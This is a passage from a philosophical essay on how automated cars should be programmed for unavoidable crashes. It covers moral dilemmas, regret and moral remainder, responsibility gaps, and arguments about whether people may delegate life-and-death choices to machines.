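His practical point is more persuasive. Human drivers can follow a general instruction to reduce harm, but software needs exact values, so he wants legislators to put numbers in the law. They should begin with what cars can measure. Cars may soon count the people in each path reliably, but predicting who will suffer life-threatening injuries is much harder. Image recognition still makes elementary errors, such as mistaking an apple with an "iPod" sticker for an iPod.

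Suppose a law required a car to minimise expected deaths, but forbade it to raise an uninvolved person's risk of dying above a fixed limit. Braking would give each of five people ahead a 40% chance of dying, or 2 expected deaths in total, while steering onto the pavement would give one pedestrian a 50% chance, or 0.5 expected deaths. The car would have to brake if the limit were 5%, but steer onto the pavement if it were 60%. A limit of zero would come closest to the Ethics Commission's rule, but it would forbid almost any swerve near other people, because each one adds some small risk for somebody.

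## Is the best available choice still a wrong, and who answers for it?

Suppose a legislature sets such a limit, and a car that obeys it steers onto the pavement, killing one pedestrian instead of the five people ahead. Her family might accept that every other option was worse and still think somebody wronged her. Whether they can consistently think both depends on whether genuine moral dilemmas exist, which philosophers have disputed since the 1960s.

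According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, an agent in a genuine dilemma ought to do each of two things and can do either, but can't do both, and neither requirement overrides the other. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who then goes mad. This isn't a genuine dilemma, because protecting people clearly matters more than returning the weapon on time. A harder example comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, both will die. She can't resolve the dilemma by ranking her duties, because she has the same duty to protect each child.

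### How two duties produce a contradiction

Suppose a driver cannot stop in time to avoid hitting two blameless pedestrians, Ana and Ben. She can steer around either of them but not both. Let A stand for "spare Ana", B for "spare Ben", O for "she ought to" and C for "she can".

1. O(A): she ought to spare Ana.
2. O(B): she ought to spare Ben.
3. Not C(A and B): she cannot spare both.
4. "Ought" implies "can": if O(X), then C(X).
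5. Separate duties combine into a joint one: if O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B).
6. From 1, 2 and 5, O(A and B): she ought to spare both.
7. From 4 and 6, C(A and B): she can spare both, which contradicts line 3.

The first three lines describe the dilemma, and the next two are general principles. Nair's *Moral Dilemmas* gives a reason for accepting each. The principle that nobody ought to do what they can't do explains why Joan could fairly complain if somebody advised her to draw a square circle. The combining principle, which philosophers call agglomeration, explains why we can reason that if Smith ought either to fight in the army or to do public service, and his religion means that he ought not to fight, then he ought to do public service.

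Since the five premises can't all be true, each side gives up one of them.

| Premise given up | Philosophers | The driver's position |
|---|---|---|
| "Ought" implies "can" | E. J. Lemmon, Roger Trigg | She ought to spare both people, although she can't |
| Agglomeration | Bernard Williams, Bas van Fraassen | She has a duty to each person, but no joint duty to spare both |
| The two separate duties | Alan Donagan, Michael Zimmerman | She ought to spare one or the other, and does no wrong if she does |

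Nair points out a problem with Lemmon's solution. If the driver still has a joint duty to do something impossible, and duties extend to whatever follows from them, she has a duty to do everything, because in standard logic anything follows from an impossibility. Williams avoids this result, but Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, considers Williams's solution too crude because it rejects every use of agglomeration, including Smith's. Beirlaen would let duties combine only when the person can fulfil them together, which preserves Smith's reasoning without giving the driver an impossible duty.

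A different derivation is harder to avoid. The driver ought to spare Ben, which means not sparing Ana. If a duty to do something is also a duty to do whatever it necessarily involves, she ought not to spare Ana. But she also ought to spare Ana, and the same act can't be both required and forbidden. Lemmon himself admitted that a logic of duty without this last principle would contain only truisms and paradoxes. Defenders of dilemmas therefore usually deny that a duty extends to everything it involves. They have a point, since it sounds odd to call the driver's duty to protect Ben a duty to run Ana over.

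### Consistent rules that still conflict

The American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that a moral code can allow dilemmas without contradicting itself, which these derivations might seem to rule out. She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all circumstances. "Never hit a pedestrian" passes this test, because there could be a world where no driver ever has to choose between two pedestrians. An automated car's hard constraints can be consistent in the same way and still forbid every action when a lorry sheds its load, and engineers who checked the constraints only for logical contradictions would miss this problem.

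The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that someone who faces a conflict of duties in this world gets no comfort from knowing that it wouldn't arise in another. Defence lawyers, for example, must keep their clients' confidences and be candid with the court. These duties would never conflict if nobody committed perjury, but that doesn't help a lawyer whose client has just lied under oath.

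Marcus also concluded that people ought to arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts arise as rarely as possible. On her view, a manufacturer can't dismiss dilemmas as bad luck, because the possibility of facing one is a reason to prevent it.

### Was the outweighed duty ever binding?

Those who deny that moral dilemmas exist often rely on W. D. Ross's prima facie duties. In Nair's example, a woman who has promised to meet a friend for lunch sees somebody drowning on her way there. Her promise is a reason to go to lunch, but all things considered, she ought to rescue the drowning person. She has only one duty overall, so she does no wrong by missing lunch.

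When neither duty is stronger, as with Ana and Ben, opponents say the overall duty is to do one or the other. This is natural when someone is choosing whom to help. If two people are drowning and a rescuer can reach only one, few would say she does wrong whichever she saves. The same answer seems right for a rescue robot.

It is less convincing for a car. Philosophers distinguish dilemmas in which more than one action is obligatory from dilemmas in which every action is forbidden. Peter Vallentyne argued that plausible principles of logic may rule out the first kind without ruling out the second. If Foot was right that people have a stricter duty not to injure others than to help them, the driver's dilemma is the second kind, because she will injure somebody whichever way she steers.

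Lisa Tessman, who defends the view that moral dilemmas exist, thinks some moral requirements are non-negotiable. Breaking one imposes a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit to others can make up for. The requirement not to kill an innocent pedestrian seems to be one of these. Donagan had already argued in 1977 that even absolute moral rules contain unstated conditions that keep them from conflicting. Enough exceptions could keep any set of rules from conflicting, but somebody would still have to work out which exception applies to Ana and which to Ben.

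### Does regret prove that someone did wrong?

Williams thought that philosophers had paid too little attention to how people feel after such choices. In *Ethical consistency* (1965), he argued that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, illustrates the difference. If a man believes that he got married on a Friday but learns that it was a Saturday, he drops the mistaken belief entirely. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and goes to Aruba, he may still regret missing New York. Similarly, acting on one duty doesn't cancel the other. This leaves a moral remainder, which is what an agent still owes or regrets after doing the best that was possible.

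Some philosophers have used this remainder to argue that dilemmas are real:

1. Whichever pedestrian the driver hits, she will feel guilty, and it will be appropriate for her to feel that way.
2. Guilt is appropriate only if a person has done wrong.
3. Therefore, the driver does wrong whichever pedestrian she hits.

McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, objects that the argument is circular, because calling the driver's feeling guilt instead of regret already assumes that she did wrong. Everyone agrees that she should feel bad, but she might appropriately feel regret, which doesn't require believing that she acted wrongly. For example, an army medic who must amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain intensely, though she has done the right thing. Fives (2024) likewise argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why someone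 should regret not acting on a defeated reason. Nair doesn't consider McConnell's objection decisive, because there may be some other way to tell guilt from regret.

The second premise is also doubtful. McConnell describes Bill, a careful driver who kills a seven-year-old boy when the boy's sledge slides under the car. Bill had the right of way, was within the speed limit and could not have seen the boy coming. He did nothing wrong but feels terrible guilt, and most people would find it disturbing if he calmly said that it wasn't his fault and that he owed the parents nothing. If guilt is an understandable response even for Bill, it is weak evidence that a driver who faced a dilemma did wrong.

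People can also owe something without having done wrong. Ross thought that someone who breaks a minor promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up to the person they promised. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) accepts that breaking such an obligation may call for an explanation, an apology or an effort to compensate, but denies that this proves a genuine dilemma. So the dead pedestrian's family could be entitled to all three even if there are no genuine moral dilemmas.

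Rosalind Hursthouse, a leading defender of virtue ethics, takes a position between the two sides. In virtue ethics, an act is right if a virtuous person would characteristically do it in the circumstances. Hursthouse separates the decision from the act in tragic dilemmas. A virtuous person can decide rightly and still do something too terrible to count as right or good. She isn't wicked, because she acts with great reluctance and pain, but the act still mars her life. This view fits the driver well because it lets her say "I decided correctly" without also saying "I did a good thing", which she would probably find impossible to say to Ana's parents.

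A correct decision at the last moment doesn't excuse earlier mistakes. Aquinas and Donagan discussed dilemmas that people bring on themselves, such as by making two promises when they know they can't keep both. A manufacturer that lets its cars go too fast past a school puts those cars in a similar position. Thomas Hill argued that morality still requires people to act rightly from each new moment on, however they got there, so the car needs a good rule for the crash, even though following it doesn't excuse the speed.

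### What a robot can't do afterwards

A robot can choose the least bad option, but it probably can't regret choosing it. Misselhorn (2024) argues in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts* that a machine can be a moral agent in a limited, functional sense if it recognises the morally relevant features of a situation and applies a suitable norm. But she writes that such machines have so far been unable to feel compassion or guilt, and that they lack the consciousness and free will that moral responsibility requires. She considers agency without responsibility the central mark of AI systems.

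The robot's lack of regret doesn't make its choice worse. If the army medic felt nothing, the amputation would still save the soldier's life. Williams thought that whether a person is admirable depends a good deal on his emotions, and a robot without emotions can't be admirable in that way. But people near a road mainly need the car to choose well.

After a crash, regret often leads a driver to visit the family, explain what happened, offer help and change how they drive. A car could play a recorded "I am sorry", but nobody would be sorry, and the family might reasonably find it insulting. Acknowledging the loss is therefore a separate task from choosing correctly, and people have to do most of it.

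| Part of the moral remainder | Who can carry it out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The manufacturer, using the car's records | The car must store the options it rejected, and the company must disclose them |
| Apology | The people who approved the car's crash rule | Lawyers may advise them to admit nothing |
| Compensation | The company, an insurer or a public fund | The money cannot reach the person who died |
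| Investigation | An independent public body | It depends on the company for much of the data |
| Redesign | Engineers and road authorities | It helps only future road users |

After Cruise's robotaxi dragged a woman in San Francisco, the company did not point out the dragging to officials. That failure to explain was separate from anything the car did. An institution can do everything in the table without feeling anything, and its engineers may still feel guilty, as Bill did. Their regret is appropriate but doesn't replace an explanation to the victim's family.

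### The case for letting nobody answer

Carrying out these duties is harder if no person is responsible for the machine's choice. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience can cause harm for which nobody can fairly answer, because their makers no longer control or foresee what they do. This is a responsibility gap. A European Commission report from 2020, which Danaher summarises, distinguishes five kinds:

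- an accountability gap, when nobody gives a public account of the harm
- a culpability gap, when there is nobody to blame
- a compensation gap, when nobody pays
- an obligation gap, when nobody has a duty to make the machine avoid harm
- a virtue gap, when nobody tries to become the kind of person who takes responsibility for machines

Most writers want to close responsibility gaps. Daniel Tigard denies that they exist, because either responsibility traces back to a human or the demand for a responsible person is misplaced. Danaher, more unusually, welcomes some gaps.

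His argument concerns tragic choices, in which an agent must sacrifice one value or obligation for another and the decision leaves a moral taint. His examples include crash dilemmas for automated vehicles. He thinks such choices are common partly because, as Tessman argues, each person is unique, so saving one person doesn't cancel a duty to another. But he doesn't need to prove that dilemmas are genuine, because the choice still burdens people who remain unsure whether they made the right trade-off.

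Danaher thinks that people cope with these choices in three ways. The examples about cars are added here.

| Strategy | Example | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion | Engineers convince themselves that their car will never face a forced choice | Less distress and less risk of paralysis | People avoid the truth, and the illusion may collapse |
| Delegation | A company leaves the choice to a regulator or a machine | The burden moves to someone or something better able to bear it | People's moral judgement may weaken, and a few individuals may suffer for everyone else |
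| Taking responsibility | A named committee chooses the rule and defends it in public | People develop moral judgement and admit what they sacrificed | Others may blame the committee too harshly or make scapegoats of its members |

Delegating to other people can be cruel to them. Social media companies, for example, employ moderators who look at traumatic material so that users don't have to. Danaher's argument for using machines instead can be set out in steps:

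1. Making a tragic choice brings distress and blame, although it may have no correct answer.
2. Delegating the choice to another person moves these costs to that person.
3. A present-day machine can make the choice without suffering.
4. The costs fall only if people don't then trace responsibility for the choice back to whoever delegated it.
5. Therefore, some responsibility gaps are worth having.

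He doesn't claim that every gap is good. People should delegate only truly tragic choices, and only to reliable systems that account for the moral trade-offs. They should also keep making enough hard choices themselves to maintain their moral judgement.

### Is the choice really the machine's?

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that anyone can lose responsibility by delegating. In Danaher's version of his argument, hospital managers let a machine divide the budget between treatments, and something goes wrong. The managers would have been responsible if they had divided the money themselves, so it is hard to see why using a machine should change that.

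Danaher answers that deciding to delegate is different from making the tragic choice. Two farmers who can't agree on how to divide a field may sensibly send the dispute to an arbitrator, and they aren't responsible for where the arbitrator draws the line. Danaher adds that nobody should bear much blame for a tragic choice, so delegation needn't remove any blame that people deserved.

The comparison with an arbitrator doesn't fit most of the crash programs researchers have described. The farmers don't tell the arbitrator how to weigh their claims, but the designers of the Munich planner chose how much total risk, equality and the worst possible harm should count. If changing those weights would have sent the car into a wall instead of a pedestrian, the designers made much of the choice in advance, and the machine calculated how their policy applied to one street. A learned system is closer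 to the arbitrator, though people still choose its training data and rewards.

Danaher concedes that programming can make trade-offs more explicit, and so harder on the people who choose them. He proposes making some systems deliberately opaque about how they balance competing values. That may spare a hospital manager some anguish, but it is a poor idea for cars. German law forbids cars to weigh people by personal characteristics such as age, and opacity would make violations much harder to detect.

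In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) explains how people can remain responsible after delegating to a system, even when nobody foresaw the harm. In one of her examples, flickering sunlight between trees delays a car's detection of a child. The car asks its passenger to take over, but she has too little time. Porter traces the harm to the people who put the system to use and to those who designed, constrained and approved it, because together they decided to delegate. That makes it fair to assess their conduct, but they aren't automatically to blame. In her view, they are blameworthy if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if the system's purpose didn't justify the risk. A company that never considered whom its cars would endanger could therefore be blameworthy even if its engineering was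 excellent.

### What victims and future road users would lose

Another objection is that companies could use responsibility gaps to avoid answering to victims. Alan Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, which means hiding one's part in an outcome by handing the decision to something else. In their example, Facebook's algorithms let advertisers target antisemites, and Facebook blamed the algorithms' complexity even though it controlled the system and profited from it.

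Danaher replies that if nobody ought to bear responsibility for a tragic choice, delegation hides nothing of value. He also wants organisations to establish openly that a choice is tragic before they delegate it. This safeguard is sensible but limited, because companies can't list every possible crash beforehand. The Cruise taxi could have avoided dragging the woman by staying where it was, so it didn't face a tragic choice. Outsiders could learn that only by investigating, which requires somebody to explain what happened.

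For serious and unexpected harms, Danaher suggests social insurance funds that compensate victims without making any individual liable. A family could receive money quickly without having to prove negligence, but they might never learn why the car turned towards their daughter.

A compensation fund can also weaken a manufacturer's financial incentive to prevent deaths. Suppose, with invented figures, that a redesign would cost a manufacturer $5 million and prevent three deaths, each of which would cost it $2 million in compensation. The redesign would save the company $6 million, more than it costs. If ten manufacturers shared all compensation equally through a fund, the same redesign would save the company only $600,000, so the company would lose money on it. The fund could charge each manufacturer according to its record. It would then have to trace each death to a manufacturer, but it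 wouldn't have to blame anyone.

The objections are weaker against a narrower version of Danaher's view, that a culpability gap can prevent unfair blame. He is right that people often look for someone to punish even when there was no good choice. Madeleine Elish has warned that users of automated driving systems can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for machines they didn't design. A culpability gap may be better than blaming a passenger, or a junior programmer who carefully implemented a defensible rule and whose legal position may already be worse than a driver's. But Danaher thinks the benefit comes mainly from telling people that the choice isn't theirs to make, and a manufacturer that believed this would have less reason to examine or improve its rule. The public doesn't need someone to blame for every death, but it still needs someone to explain the deaths, pay compensation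 and try to prevent more.

### Misselhorn's case against delegating life and death

Misselhorn thinks that people shouldn't delegate these decisions at all. She discusses weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and concludes that leaving life-and-death decisions to machines is wrong even in war. She presents three objections:

- **Responsibility.** Robert Sparrow argued that killing in war is permissible only if somebody bears responsibility for it. Nobody does if a weapon breaks the rules of war when no one programmed it to, foresaw it or could control the weapon once the operation had begun.
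- **Human agency.** Alex Leveringhaus values a person's ability to hold back. A soldier may spare an enemy he finds naked and defenceless, although the rules of war would let him shoot. A machine would kill without hesitating.
- **Moral duty.** Misselhorn's own objection is that nobody has a moral duty to kill in war. Killing is at most permissible, so a person must decide whether to do it and take responsibility for that decision.

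She considers the objection from duty the most fundamental. If soldiers had a duty to kill in some situation, showing mercy would be wrong. She thinks they have no such duty, so the human ability to refrain from killing is still valuable.

The objection about human agency doesn't transfer well to a car in a forced choice, because a soldier who holds his fire may harm nobody, while a driver who takes pity on Ana hits Ben. The objection from duty transfers better. A person would have nothing left to decide if morality strictly required the car to hit the smaller group, but people disagree about the right principle and the law leaves many cases open. By Misselhorn's reasoning, a person should therefore decide and answer for the decision. A drone that can circle for several minutes may allow time for that, but a car with less than a second doesn't, so the only human decision is the choice of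 its rule. Misselhorn could object that choosing a general rule months earlier differs from deciding about a particular person's life. An opponent could reply that a rule can be a more careful decision than a frightened driver's reflex.

Misselhorn also explains why a human's formal approval isn't enough. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed a weapon system with a "responsibility advisor", through which operators accept responsibility by entering their name and duty number. Misselhorn points out that the operator may have no information except what the system provides, and can hardly stay alert for hours and then intervene within seconds. It also seems unfair to her that the operator takes full responsibility while the programmers take none. A passenger's tap on "accept" in a robotaxi app isn't enough either, because the passenger can't inspect or change the crash rule. The executives who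 approve that rule can do both, and they have months to think about it.
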